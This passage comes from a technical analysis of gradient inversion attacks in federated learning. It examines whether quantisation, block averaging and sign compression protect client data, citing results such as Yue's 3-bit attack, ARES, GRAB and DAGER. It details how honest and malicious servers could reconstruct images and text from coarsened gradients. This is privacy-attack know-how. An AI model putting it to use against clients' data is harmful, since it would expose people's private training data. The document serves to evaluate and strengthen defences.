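For block averaging, the attacker minimises $\lVert Pg' - Pg\rVert^2$, where $P$ is the block-averaging matrix. No approximation is necessary, because $P$ is linear and its derivative is $P$ itself. Since $P$ is also an orthogonal projection, the distance that an unadapted attack uses splits into two parts:

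$$\lVert g' - Pg\rVert^2 = \lVert Pg' - Pg\rVert^2 + \lVert g' - Pg'\rVert^2.$$

The first part is the adapted objective, and the second penalises any image whose gradient varies within blocks. This penalty is why the flatter image scored better than the true one in the four-pixel example.

The cosine objective has a similar flaw. The unadapted cosine equals the adapted one multiplied by $\lVert Pg'\rVert/\lVert g'\rVert$, which again favours gradients that are flat within blocks. Drawing a new partition every round does not stop the adapted attack if the server knows each partition, because the server can use that round's $P$.

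Medians are harder to handle because a small change in the trial image alters a block's median only through the entry currently in the middle, so the search gets a slope from only one of the block's $k$ entries. An attacker could start with a weighted average of the entries near the middle instead of the median, then shift the weight towards the middle entry as the search proceeds.

### Rounding

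A rounded entry stays the same under small changes to the image and then jumps to the next level. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the search gets no direction from it. The attacker can instead measure how far each trial entry lies outside the interval that the received level represents. For levels spaced $\Delta$ apart and a received value $q_i$, this gives

$$\sum_i \max\!\left(0,\; |g'_i - q_i| - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right)^2,$$

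which is zero exactly when the trial gradient is consistent with the message. (The top and bottom levels need one-sided intervals if the quantiser clips.)

Random rounding is easier to attack, because the probabilities themselves provide a slope. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, derive the best possible attack on a randomised defence. In its practical form, the attacker looks for the image that maximises

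$$\log p(\text{message} \mid x') + \log p(x').$$

The defence determines the first term, and the second is the prior. The squared-distance attack of Zhu and colleagues is the special case in which the defence adds Gaussian noise and the prior gives every image equal probability.

Balunović and colleagues did not test a quantiser, but the first term is easy to work out for QSGD. Let $u_i$ be the trial entry and $q_i$ the received level, both measured in steps and using the scale that the client sent. The client would have sent that level with probability $1 - |u_i - q_i|$ if the two are less than one step apart, and never otherwise. The log-probability of the whole message is therefore

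$$\sum_i \log\big(1 - |u_i - q_i|\big).$$

In the four-pixel example with two levels above zero, the true image produces the most likely message for neuron 1 with probability 0.31. A grey trial image happens to fit neuron 1's target exactly, so its gradient for that neuron is zero and the image could not have produced that message.

Experiments by Balunović and colleagues show that an attack matched to the defence can reconstruct data more accurately than one using a standard distance. In one test on CIFAR-10 with an untrained network, the client set a random half of the gradient entries to zero and then added Gaussian noise. The matched attack reached 20.7 dB, compared with 16.6 dB for squared distance and 18.7 dB for the cosine. When the client added only Gaussian noise, the matched attack and squared distance scored within 0.1 dB of each other, as expected, because they are then the same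 attack.

They also broke Soteria, a defence that alters the gradient of a single layer, by leaving that layer out of the comparison. Although that layer held about 80% of the network's weights, the attack still rebuilt images almost perfectly early in training. The same method could work against quantisation. Alistarh and colleagues leave small gradient matrices unrounded, so an attacker could give the unrounded entries more weight than the rounded ones.

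### Signs

Two published attacks adapt the search to signs in different ways. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, penalise only the trial entries that have the wrong sign. With $s_i$ for the received sign, their objective for a single image is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\, -g'_i s_i)^2.$$

Yue and colleagues replace the sign function with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1, and minimise

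$$\sum_i \big(\tanh(g'_i) - s_i\big)^2.$$

Both objectives have weaknesses, which the four-pixel example brings out:

| Trial image | Wrong-sign penalty | Tanh distance |
|---|---|---|
| True image (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6) | 0 | 6.57 |
| One lit pixel (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 6.23 |
| Image the model already fits (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | 0 | 10.00 |

The wrong-sign penalty cannot separate the three images. It is zero even for an image with no gradient, because a zero entry never has the wrong sign. The tanh distance rules that image out but is lower for the single lit pixel than for the true image, because tanh approaches 1 only for entries well above 1, so large gradients score better. Dividing the trial gradient by 0.01 before taking the tanh would correct this, lowering the true image's distance to about 0.001 and leaving the single pixel's distance at 6. But if the divisor is too small, the curve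 becomes nearly as flat as the sign function and the slope disappears again.

Gradient entries are usually much smaller than 1 in magnitude, where tanh is almost linear. Unless Yue and colleagues rescaled the gradients, their objective therefore mostly measured how closely an image's gradient pointed in the direction of the received signs. This is cruder than matching the signs themselves, but the attack still recovered images.

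### Photographs from 3-bit gradients

The attack by Yue and colleagues, first released in 2022 and presented at USENIX Security 2023, overturned earlier claims that low-precision gradients are safe. The private data were ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels, and the main tests used LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network. The tests on coarsened gradients used batches of 16 and five local epochs, as the undefended test did. Yue and colleagues assumed an honest-but-curious server that had already worked out the labels.

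The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker fills an image with random noise and shrinks it fourfold in each direction, which leaves a sixteenth of the unknowns.
2. It enlarges the small image by interpolation, runs it through the shared model and computes the resulting gradient.
3. It adjusts the small image to bring this gradient closer to the received one. About 100 adjustments are enough, compared with around 10,000 for a search over every pixel.
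4. It enlarges the result once more and passes it through a repair network. Yue and colleagues trained this network on ImageNet photographs that they had shrunk, blurred and made noisy, so that it learned to restore the originals.

The attack produced recognisable images from gradients compressed with a 3-bit uniform quantiser, with 3-bit QSGD, and to signs alone. The sign-only images had low contrast because signs carry no magnitudes, so Yue and colleagues stretched the contrast afterwards. Average SSIM was 0.37, which they think understates the quality of images that show the main object and much of the background.

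Only the attack on signs was adapted. For the 3-bit gradients, the search used the ordinary squared distance and did not round the trial gradient. With random rounding this matters less than one might expect. The errors of an unbiased quantiser $Q$ average to zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g' - Q(g)\rVert^2 = \lVert g' - g\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert Q(g) - g\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every trial image, so on average the true image still has the smallest distance. This argument does not apply to the uniform quantiser, which rounds deterministically, or to block averaging, whose residual is the same every time.

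Having fewer unknowns also helps the attacker, because rounding noise distorts the reconstruction only to the extent that changes in the unknowns can reproduce it in the gradient. If the rounding errors are independent and the gradient responds roughly linearly to the image, reducing the number of unknowns by a factor of 16 also reduces the squared noise that the search fits by a factor of 16. An attacker who also used the interval each value was rounded from should do better still, so the 3-bit results probably understate the leak.

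Yue and colleagues tested the attack on uncompressed gradients, removing one part at a time. Without the repair network, the images were blurry and distorted but showed some structure. Without the smaller search image, they were unrecognisable even after 20,000 adjustments and a pass through the repair network. Using both parts improved LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2.

It is unclear from that score how much of the detail came from the gradient. The search determines only one number in sixteen, so anything much finer than four pixels, such as fur or lettering, has to come from interpolation and the repair network, which was trained on the same kind of photographs as those in the test. The ablation lacks a useful control, which would be to shrink the true photograph to 32 by 32 pixels and pass it through the same network. If the result also scored about 0.2, the search would have recovered nearly everything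 that the small image can hold. The coarse content, such as the position of an object and the colours around it, must still come largely from the gradient, since the repair network could not fix the output of a failed search.

A second version of the attack relies even more on learned detail. It searches the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator that also receives the class label, for a picture similar to the first reconstruction. To measure similarity in content, Yue and colleagues compared the descriptive tags that a classifier gave to the original and rebuilt images. For four photographs, the generator raised the tag overlap from 0.25–0.43 to 0.58–0.63, but pixel accuracy, measured by PSNR, fell from 21–22 dB to 14–15 dB. Other pictures of the same class had a tag overlap of about 0.25. The attack did not reveal the identity of people in photographs of faces, and a convincing face in a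 reconstruction may belong to nobody in the client's data.

### Training a network to invert the gradient

An attacker can also train a network to reconstruct inputs from coarsened gradients. Wu and colleagues compute gradients on the shared model for public data that resembles the client's, apply the client's defence to those gradients, and train the network on the resulting pairs of gradients and inputs. Training doesn't require the derivative of $C$, so the method works for signs, medians and any other rule that the attacker can run.

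They tested it on CIFAR-10 against two searches that they had adapted to signs. One was the attack of Geiping and colleagues, and the other searched through the outputs of an image generator. The table gives the PSNR for one image per gradient:

| Attack | LeNet, full gradient | LeNet, signs | ResNet-20, full gradient | ResNet-20, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of Geiping and colleagues | 22.3 dB | 10.0 dB | 9.3 dB | 8.4 dB |
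| Generator search | 33.4 dB | 13.6 dB | 12.6 dB | 10.4 dB |
| Trained network | 24.8 dB | 19.0 dB | 18.0 dB | 19.4 dB |

For comparison, a plain image in the dataset's average colour would score about 12 dB, because CIFAR pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25. Three of the four searches on signs did worse than that, so adapting the objective does not guarantee a strong attack. The trained network clearly extracted some information from the signs, but its PSNR overstates the quality of its images because it was trained to minimise squared error, which favours blurry averages of plausible images. On LeNet, its lead over the generator search was much smaller in LPIPS, at 0.40 against 0.47.

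On ResNet-20, the attack network did better with signs than with the full gradient. Signs cannot contain more information than the gradient they come from, so they must have been easier to learn from. A higher score for one coarsening than for another may likewise reflect the attacker's training rather than the amount of information left.

The results on text support the same point more strongly. Wu and colleagues attacked a small language model with sequences of 16 tokens (words or word fragments). An adapted search recovered every token from the signs but only 74% from the full gradient. They checked this suspicious result and concluded that the sign objective happened to suit the problem better. The trained network recovered 71% from the signs. On a different task, classifying sentences with a BERT model, the trained network did better than the search, recovering 64% of tokens from the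 signs compared with under 2%. Someone who had tried only the search could have concluded that signs were safe on this second task.

Wu and colleagues also provide indirect evidence about block averaging. To save memory, they summed gradient entries in random bins, as *Verifiably Forgotten?* did, so their trained network in effect inverted block means. The bins held about two entries on average for ResNet-20, ten for the small language model and 100 for BERT. With no other defence, the network recovered 90% of tokens from the small language model and 62% from BERT.

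Random blocks of 100 entries can therefore leave much of a sentence recoverable. This is unsurprising because BERT's 86 million trainable parameters leave about 860,000 sums, while 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 amount to only about 250 bits. The recovery figure for BERT may be somewhat inflated, since some test sentences end in padding, which is easy to predict. The result does not carry over to blocks aligned along a neuron.

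The method depends on suitable public data. On LeNet, 5,000 CIFAR images worked nearly as well as 50,000, but images from entirely different classes gave very poor reconstructions. Wu and colleagues partly fixed this by adding synthetic images with the frequency statistics of natural ones. With gradients reduced to their signs, the mean squared error was then 0.036, compared with 0.014 for a network trained on matching data. Each network took about an hour and a half to train. Because gradients depend on the current model, an attacker would probably have to retrain or at least update its network for each round it attacks.

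The TRACE attack on household robots lacked this kind of training on coarsened gradients.

### Generators as priors

When coarsening leaves many images consistent with the message, an attacker can use a stronger prior to choose among them. Li and colleagues search the inputs of a trained image generator instead of the pixels, so every candidate looks like a photograph. Their preferred search method, CMA-ES, generates a group of candidates, keeps the better ones and draws the next group near them. It needs only the value of the objective, so an attacker could use it with deterministic rounding without a smooth substitute.

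Li and colleagues tested pruning, which is the closest they came to testing rounding or block means. They set 90% of gradient entries to zero and used one image per gradient and an untrained ResNet-18. Their attack had an LPIPS of 0.16 on faces and 0.52 on ImageNet, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for the attack of Geiping and colleagues. The improvement combines the effects of the prior, the search method and the adaptation to pruning, which the older attack lacked. The reconstructed faces had the right hair, skin colour and pose but did not exactly match the people in the photographs. In one ImageNet example, the reconstruction included the dog but not the person beside it.

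Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are a newer kind of prior. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the received gradient to steer each step. On faces and a small convolutional network, this attack reached 41.1 dB without a defence, compared with 17.1 dB for the attack of Geiping and colleagues. Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 lowered these scores to 15.0 dB and 11.3 dB, narrowing the gap from 24.0 dB to 3.7 dB.

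Meng and colleagues tested only noise, but their results give a rough idea of what to expect from random rounding. With levels spaced $\Delta$ apart, random rounding has an average variance of $\Delta^2/6$ for entries spread evenly between levels. A spacing of 0.025 therefore gives a variance of about 0.0001, and the attack reached 28.0 dB against noise of that variance. A spacing of 0.08 gives a variance of about 0.001, for which the attack reached 24.1 dB. Laplacian noise of the same variance gave nearly the same scores as Gaussian noise, which suggests the exact shape of the error distribution matters little.

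Those scores probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve. Under noise, the reconstruction first approaches the true image and then drifts away as it starts to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues report the score at the best point, which a real attacker could not identify without the original image. The attack also failed on ResNet-18 despite the prior, reaching only 10.8 dB on faces even without noise.

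Several other recent papers, including *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, do not test their attacks on coarsened gradients. Rounding would break the exact check that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack runs on each candidate image. The attacker would have to accept any candidate within the rounding interval and might accept false ones.

A failed attack on a coarsened gradient can mean either that the information is gone or that the search failed to find it. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) offers a diagnostic that takes little compute to help distinguish these cases. It also finds that such searches are unlikely to succeed in modern, well-tuned image systems with an honest-but-curious server. When the true image is available, researchers can run a simpler check by evaluating the attack's objective on it. If the true image scores better than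 the reconstruction, the search failed and the result is no evidence of protection.

### ARES against quantised batches

ARES, which Gong and colleagues published in March 2026, is the most recent of these attacks that has been tested on quantised gradients. It assumes a dishonest server that changes the model's weights and biases but not its architecture.

In a convolutional network, the server gives the first layer random weights and makes any later convolutional layers pass their inputs on unchanged. It then gives all neurons in the first fully connected layer the same weights but different biases. The shared weights give each image a single score, and each neuron activates only for images whose score exceeds its threshold. If the scores of two neighbouring images are far enough apart, some neuron activates for one and not the other. Subtracting the gradients of two neurons whose thresholds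 have only one image's score between them isolates that image, and dividing the weight part of the difference by the bias part gives the image's features. To turn the features into pixels, ARES searches for a combination of a few cosine waves that would produce them, much as JPEG compression represents a photograph.

Without a defence, ARES rebuilt ImageNet batches of 32 with an average PSNR of 105 dB, compared with 16.6 dB for Robbing the Fed, an earlier active attack. Gong and colleagues then quantised the gradients at several bit widths. They plot the individual scores and report that, overall, ARES had 5 times the PSNR of the earlier attack on a convolutional network and 1.35 times on a fully connected one.

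A ratio of decibels is hard to interpret because decibels are already logarithmic. If the earlier attack had kept its 16.6 dB, five times that would be 83 dB, or a typical pixel error of 0.00007, which is far smaller than 8-bit rounding would normally allow. Either the earlier attack did much worse under quantisation, or the ratio mostly reflects results at the higher bit widths. We can't conclude from it that ARES works well at 2 or 3 bits.

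The method's algebra suggests that coarse rounding should reduce its accuracy. The gradient of the neuron that the most images activate sums the contributions of all 32 images, and it sets the scale if the whole layer shares one. If the images contribute about equally and with the same sign, an 8-bit quantiser, which has 127 levels above zero, leaves about four levels for each image. The subtraction then adds the rounding errors of two neurons. At 16 bits, each image would have about 1,000 levels.

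Random rounding would let the server recover some of that precision. The convolutional network in these tests has 1,024 neurons in the attacked layer, so with 32 images about 32 neurons fall between one image's score and the next. If the server also makes the next layer treat these neurons alike, they all have the same gradient. Random rounding gives each copy of that gradient an independent error, whereas deterministic rounding gives them all the same one, so with random rounding the server could average the 32 copies and reduce the error by a factor of nearly six.

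## Training conditions and attackers that change the outcome

Gradient inversion works best on the gradient of a single example, computed in one step. Many clients train on hundreds of examples before sending anything, and combining that many can hide an example better than 8-bit rounding does. An attacker who alters the model can undo much of that protection, and text is easier to recover than images in some respects. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions on uncompressed gradients, so the statements below about how the conditions interact with coarsening are derivations unless a source is cited.

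### The dispute over realistic conditions

Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, argue that inversion is a weak threat in ordinary federated learning, as does *SoK*, the survey by Du and colleagues. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, and Zhu, Yang and colleagues, in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, report that they can rebuild data under practical conditions. The measurements are closer than the conclusions suggest. All of those below come from an honest-but-curious server and uncompressed updates:

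| Work | Data and model | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Small images, LeNet with weights that favour the attack | One image: recognisable | 16 images: one of them recognisable |
| *SoK* | Four CIFAR-10 images | One local step: LPIPS 0.02 | Eight local steps: LPIPS 0.25 |
| Fan and colleagues | Tissue photographs, pretrained ResNet-10 | 16 images, one step: 18.4 dB | 192 images over 12 steps: 13.6 dB |
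| *Cracking Federated Privacy* | CIFAR-10, untrained ResNet-18 | One image: 47.7 dB | 16 images: 13.6 dB |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a leak. *SoK* treats any image with an LPIPS above 0.1 as completely unrecognisable. The images that Fan and colleagues rebuilt after 12 local steps had an average LPIPS of 0.34, yet three volunteers judged that 20.4% of them strongly matched the originals. LPIPS values for 32-pixel and 224-pixel images are not strictly comparable, but a fixed cutoff of 0.1 is clearly too strict for the larger ones. The 20.4% is probably an overestimate, because Fan and colleagues paired each original with the most similar reconstruction, and two photographs of the same tissue can look alike.

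Details of the code matter at least as much. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch during training and stored averages during evaluation. Clients compute gradients in training mode. Wang and colleagues found that the attack code released by Geiping and colleagues put the client's model in evaluation mode. When they switched it to training mode, the attack failed completely on untrained ResNets.

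The main tests in *Cracking Federated Privacy* use a framework that typically runs in evaluation mode too, so the 47.7 dB result on an untrained network is weak evidence about real clients. Its results on trained networks are stronger evidence, because Wang and colleagues found that training and evaluation modes give similar reconstructions once a network is trained. The attack rebuilt single photographs of faces from a classifier with 77.3% accuracy, with an LPIPS of 0.29.

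The code of Fan and colleagues uses training mode, but according to *Cracking Federated Privacy* it replaces the usual ReLU activation with the smoother sigmoid. Zhu, Yang and colleagues ran the same attack in their own framework on a pretrained ResNet-18, with 16 tissue images per batch, and it reached only 12.3 dB. This is not an exact replication, because they had to adapt the code to a different image size. In the original setup, the attack worked well again and beat Zhu, Yang and colleagues' own attack.

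The 12 local steps used by Fan and colleagues are also less demanding than they sound, because the learning rate was only 0.0001. If the gradients are of similar size, 12 steps at that rate move the model about an eighth as far as one step at 0.01, so the update is nearly a plain average gradient over 192 images. Wang and colleagues used a rate of 0.01 in their training runs, where a client with 500 CIFAR-10 images took about 80 steps per round.

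Based on these results, I think data reconstruction is a serious risk for clients that send gradients from one or a few examples, and a much smaller risk for clients that take many large steps over hundreds of images.

### Rounded gradients in the same studies

*SoK* and Fan and colleagues both tested quantisation and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *SoK*, 100 clients trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and rounding to 2 bits stopped two standard attacks while lowering accuracy by no more than 5%. In Fan and colleagues' tests, clients used between 1 and 32 bits per entry, and quantisation pushed PSNR below 10 dB only when accuracy had fallen to about 10%.

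A poor quantiser probably caused that collapse in accuracy. The tissue dataset has five classes, so guessing would give about 20%, and Karimireddy and colleagues lost almost no accuracy at one bit per entry when they used error feedback. But the 2-bit result in *SoK* is weak evidence of privacy, because the two attacks compared an unrounded trial gradient with a rounded one.

Which entries survive rounding may matter more than the number of bits. Fan and colleagues' attack matches only the half of the entries that are largest in the trial gradient. It worked about as well with just the largest 20% of the client's entries as with all of them, whereas the smallest 20% were nearly useless. A quantiser with one scale for a whole layer keeps the large entries and rounds the small ones to zero, so it discards the entries that help this attack least.

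Some layers also leak far more than others. In a test on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, *SoK* matched only the gradient of a single early block, with 2.3% of the parameters, and obtained better images than from the full gradient (LPIPS 0.09 against 0.20). The common practice of leaving small layers unrounded is therefore risky. Alistarh and colleagues do this for gradient matrices with fewer than 10,000 entries, so the gradient of a standard ResNet-18's first layer, which has 9,408, would reach the server at full precision.

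The other two studies tested pruning instead of rounding. Wang and colleagues found that dropping the smallest 80% of entries gave little protection, and *Cracking Federated Privacy* still recovered recognisable faces at 70% pruning. Its attack first aligns the direction of the trial gradient with that of the received one and then refines the sizes of the entries, which raised PSNR on faces from 14.7 to 20.6 dB. Coarse rounding would probably disrupt the second stage more than the first and leave the attacker with a rough likeness.

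### Batch size and local steps

Rounding gives more protection when batches are larger. Suppose $B$ images contribute gradients of similar size with unrelated signs. The entries of the average are about $\sqrt B$ times smaller than those of one image's gradient, so a quantiser scaled to the largest entry uses steps about $\sqrt B$ times smaller. But each image's share of the average is $B$ times smaller, so it spans about $\sqrt B$ times fewer levels. With 64 images, an 8-bit quantiser leaves about 16 levels above zero for each image's share, roughly what a 5-bit quantiser would give a single image. A bit width that withstands attacks on batches of 64 may therefore fail for a client with one image.

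For block averaging, every image in the update adds unknowns. With 192 tissue photographs there are 28.9 million pixel values, several times the number of parameters in a ResNet-10, so the server has too few equations even without averaging. *SoK* proves that some other input then produces the same gradient. This weakens the argument by Fan and colleagues that attacks fail because they search poorly and that the true images are usually the only solution. They support it with a count for small handwritten digits, but in their hardest setting the unknowns outnumber the equations. What the attack recovers there depends heavily on its prior.

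Local steps also make the attack harder. The client coarsens only the total change, at the end, so an adapted attacker has to simulate every step before applying the same coarsening. The gradients after the first step also depend on weights that the server never receives. In *SoK*, ten small batches of CIFAR-10 images raised LPIPS from 0.02 to 0.14, and knowing the client's batch size barely helped the attacker.

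Wang and colleagues found that when a client used the same few images at every step, additional epochs seemed to put more private detail into the updates of a ResNet-152, so more training steps are not always safer. Rounding would not offset this, because a quantiser that adapts its scale widens its rounding intervals along with the size of the update.

### Early and late training

Inversion usually works better early in training, though studies disagree about how much. *SoK* reports that the reconstruction PSNR for a VGG-11 classifier fell below 10 dB after about 15 of 100 rounds and stayed there. Fan and colleagues measured a smaller gap, with 19.6 dB for random weights and 17.7 dB for pretrained ones, and saw little further change after the first several rounds.

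Gradients shrink as a model improves, and the effect on a quantiser depends on how its scale is set. If the levels are fixed, more entries become zero each round, which increases privacy but eventually stops training. If the client sets the scale from the largest current entry, relative precision stays the same and late gradients get no extra protection. Block averaging is linear, so its effect doesn't depend on the size of the gradient either.

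### Many rounds on the same data

In the CIFAR-10 training runs of Wang and colleagues, the server picked 10 of 100 clients in each of 150 rounds, so a typical client took part 15 times. A client that trains for whole epochs uses the same images each time, although in a different order. The server could then look for one set of images $x'$ that fits all the messages:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{t} D\big(C_t(g'_t),\, C_t(g_t)\big),$$

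where $t$ runs over the rounds and $g'_t$ is the trial gradient, or simulated update, for round $t$.

Random rounding loses the most protection over repeated rounds, because its errors are independent and average out. Averaging fifteen equally informative rounds would reduce the error by a factor of almost four. Deterministic rounding with a shared scale also leaks more over time, because training changes the neurons' relative sensitivities, so each round splits the range of grey values at different points.

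Using a separate scale for each neuron avoids the problem for a single image in the first layer, because the divisions never move there. Fixed, aligned blocks also avoid it. Error feedback makes the problem worse because it sends the residual later.

*Cracking Federated Privacy* restricts the attacker to one round and acknowledges that observing several could strengthen an attack. Single-round tests may therefore understate the risk to clients that take part often.

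### Secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, clients encrypt or mask their updates so that the server learns only the sum. This has the same effect as a much larger batch. In the 12-step setting of Fan and colleagues, reconstruction quality dropped sharply when the sum covered two clients, and the attack failed with three, or 576 images. In their test, secure aggregation added about 700 seconds of computation per client in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds of training.

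Block averaging and quantisation fit well with secure aggregation. Masking usually works on whole numbers, so clients have to quantise anyway. They need a common scale because the server cannot decode each client's numbers separately. Block means add up correctly if all clients use the same blocks. If clients send gradient signs, the server sees only the tally of votes.

Block averaging and summing gradients across clients strengthen each other. For ResNet-18 and one CIFAR image, blocks can reach about 3,800 entries before there are fewer equations than unknowns. If the server sees only the sum of the gradients from 100 clients with one image each, the limit falls to 38 entries. Summing helps random rounding less, because the clients' rounding errors partly cancel.

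All of this depends on the other clients' data contributing to the sum. Fan and colleagues note that a server can remove the other clients' gradients from the sum by sending out specially crafted parameters. The sum then contains only the target's coarsened gradient.

### Servers that alter the model

An active server can also single out one example within a batch. The Fishing attack does this by changing only the classification layer's weights, so that examples of a chosen class produce far larger gradients than the rest. Wang and colleagues tested it on batches of 128 CIFAR-100 images with a pretrained ResNet-18. When only one image belonged to the chosen class, the attack recovered it very well. With two such images it recovered only some features, and without the altered weights it failed completely. Pruning 80% of the gradient entries gave little protection. The attack works only if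 clients send single-step gradients, and it also failed on a vision transformer.

Rounding may even help such a server. Suppose the target contributes 10,000 times as much to the gradient as any other image. If the signs of the other 127 images' contributions are unrelated, those images together would typically add about 0.1% of the target's contribution. Half a step of an 8-bit quantiser is 0.4% of the largest entry, so rounding would remove most traces of the other images and leave a slightly coarse gradient of the target.

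Aligned blocks do not stop an active server either. Convolutional layers can shift an image sideways, so the server could use them to send four copies of a digit to the fully connected layer, shifted by zero, one, two and three pixels. Blocks of four then average a different run of pixels in each copy. The shifts bring in zeros at the edge, so one block contains only the first pixel of a row, another only the first two, and so on. The server can recover every pixel by multiplying each average by four to get the block's sum, then subtracting the sums from one another.

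Sending only the signs of gradients fails in a similar way. The server can set a convolutional filter to output the amount by which a pixel exceeds a threshold brightness, or zero if the pixel is darker. In a neuron with a negative $\delta_i$, the sign of each weight gradient then shows whether the corresponding pixel is brighter than the threshold, provided the client encodes zero as positive. With 64 filters, each with a different threshold, the server can distinguish about 64 shades of grey. An active server can thus recover a good copy of a photograph from signs, even though an honest-but-curious server could learn almost nothing about the photograph from them. These filters look unusual, so a client that inspects the model might notice them. ARES relies on comparable changes to isolate images.

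### Defences that made reconstruction easier

The attacker can also be another client. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a client that sends harmful updates to slow training and reconstructs other clients' data from the change between two successive global models. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because every client receives the global model.

The paper reports that a badly chosen defence can make the attacker's rebuilt images 10–15% better than they would be with no defence. It tested client-added noise and robust aggregation, in which the server tries to exclude harmful updates, but it did not test compression. One of the aggregation rules takes the median of each parameter across clients, which is unrelated to the block median.

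Even with this improvement, the reconstructions were poor. In one comparison after ten rounds, the lowest average error on handwritten digits was about 0.25 per pixel, or 12.1 dB, while a black image would score about 10 dB if pixels run from 0 to 1. The proposed explanation is still relevant to coarsening, because defences that slow learning keep the model in its early, leakier state for longer. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* found that stronger noise often made reconstruction easier during the first 20 rounds. A crude quantiser or a fixed partition might have the same side effect, but this is a conjecture.

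### Text models

Language models read text as tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker only needs a gradient precise enough to rule out the wrong tokens. This is consistent with the test in which Wu and colleagues recovered short sequences using only the signs of the gradients.

The simplest leak comes from the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token. Only the rows for tokens in the batch receive a nonzero gradient, unless the model reuses the table in its output layer. Random rounding hardly hides which tokens these are. With 768 entries per row, even if each has a 1% chance of staying nonzero, the chance that at least one does is 99.96%. Rounding never makes a zero nonzero, so it creates no false positives. Freezing the table during training prevents this leak.

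*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) attacks BERT-type models with frozen embeddings and active dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Its method, GRAB, treats the dropout pattern as an additional unknown and alternates between searching for tokens and reordering them. GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the text in benchmark settings and beat the best earlier attack by up to 48.5 percentage points in practical ones. It also withstood noise and pruning. Since the search works with an unknown dropout pattern, an unknown quantiser scale would probably not stop it.

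**Testing the gradient's span.** Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FEDSPY-LLM*, describe an earlier attack, DAGER, that tests each candidate token directly. Let $X$ hold one input vector per token and $\delta$ the matching sensitivities. The gradient of the first attention layer's weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\delta,$$

so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the input vectors. If there are fewer tokens than dimensions, a candidate belongs to the text only if its vector lies in the span of these columns, meaning that some combination of them reproduces it.

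Rounding breaks the exact version of this test. The errors point in all directions, so the columns of the rounded matrix generally span the whole space and every candidate passes. The attacker can repair the test by keeping only the strongest directions and accepting candidates that lie close to the subspace they span.

In an example with 16 equally influential tokens and a 768 by 768 gradient matrix whose largest entry is 20 times the typical one, 8-bit rounding causes an error of about 1% in the recovered directions. An unrelated vector would have about 99% of its length outside those directions. Random rounding to 4 bits raises the error to at most about a third, which still leaves a clear gap between the tokens and an unrelated vector. The gap would be smaller in practice because real token vectors resemble one another, and tokens with little influence on the gradient would be lost first.

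Even the exact test still works after block averaging if the blocks are aligned. Averaging across output neurons gives new weighted sums of the same vectors. Averaging along the input reduces their dimension, but the attacker can reduce every vector in the vocabulary in the same way. Blocks of 16 leave 48 columns in the first case and 48 dimensions in the second, more than enough for 16 tokens. Block medians would break the test because they are not linear.

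Clients often fine-tune language models with low-rank adapters, pairs of narrow matrices whose product is added to the frozen weights. A rank-8 adapter reveals at most eight directions, so the exact test generally fails on a 16-token sentence even without rounding. Meerza and colleagues also report that low-rank updates make true tokens harder to distinguish from others. Their attack uses the span to guide a search rather than as a strict test, and it penalises movement in directions the gradient does not determine. They report good reconstructions from adapter gradients and from batches of up to 128.

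Rounding is also a stronger defence when the gradient has fewer entries. The input-side matrix of a rank-8 adapter has 6,144 gradient entries, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix, so random errors average out less. Under the same assumptions as before, but with only eight tokens, 8-bit rounding produces an error of about 5%. At 4 bits the error exceeds the signal, so an attacker would need information from other layers or a strong language prior. The same 4-bit quantiser can therefore hide much of a sentence when the client trains only an adapter, but leave it exposed when the client trains the whole model.

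## What can be proved about the remaining leakage

Deterministic rounding and block averaging provide no differential privacy guarantee on their own, however coarse they are. Random rounding can provide one, but only if every gradient could have produced every message. Other theorems limit how accurately any attack can rebuild an image, and some of them apply to coarsened gradients. Statements below without a named source are derivations.

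### Why coarsening alone is not differentially private

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A random mechanism $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of messages,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, for example, any message is at most about 11% more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour. A positive $\delta$ allows a small probability of exceeding that limit.

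A deterministic coarsening always sends the same message for a given dataset. If two neighbouring datasets produce different messages, the first dataset's message has probability 1 under that dataset and 0 under the other. The differential privacy condition then becomes $1 \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \delta$, which requires $\delta = 1$ for every finite $\varepsilon$. Every mechanism satisfies the condition when $\delta = 1$, so it gives no privacy guarantee.

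The five evenly spaced levels in the earlier example were 0.225 apart, so entries switch from level 0 to level 0.225 at 0.1125. If one person's record moves an entry from 0.112 to 0.113, the client sends 0 without the record and 0.225 with it, so the message reveals whether the record was included. Using fewer levels moves the thresholds but doesn't remove them, and sending only signs still leaves a threshold at zero. Block means have no thresholds, so any change in a block's mean changes the message.

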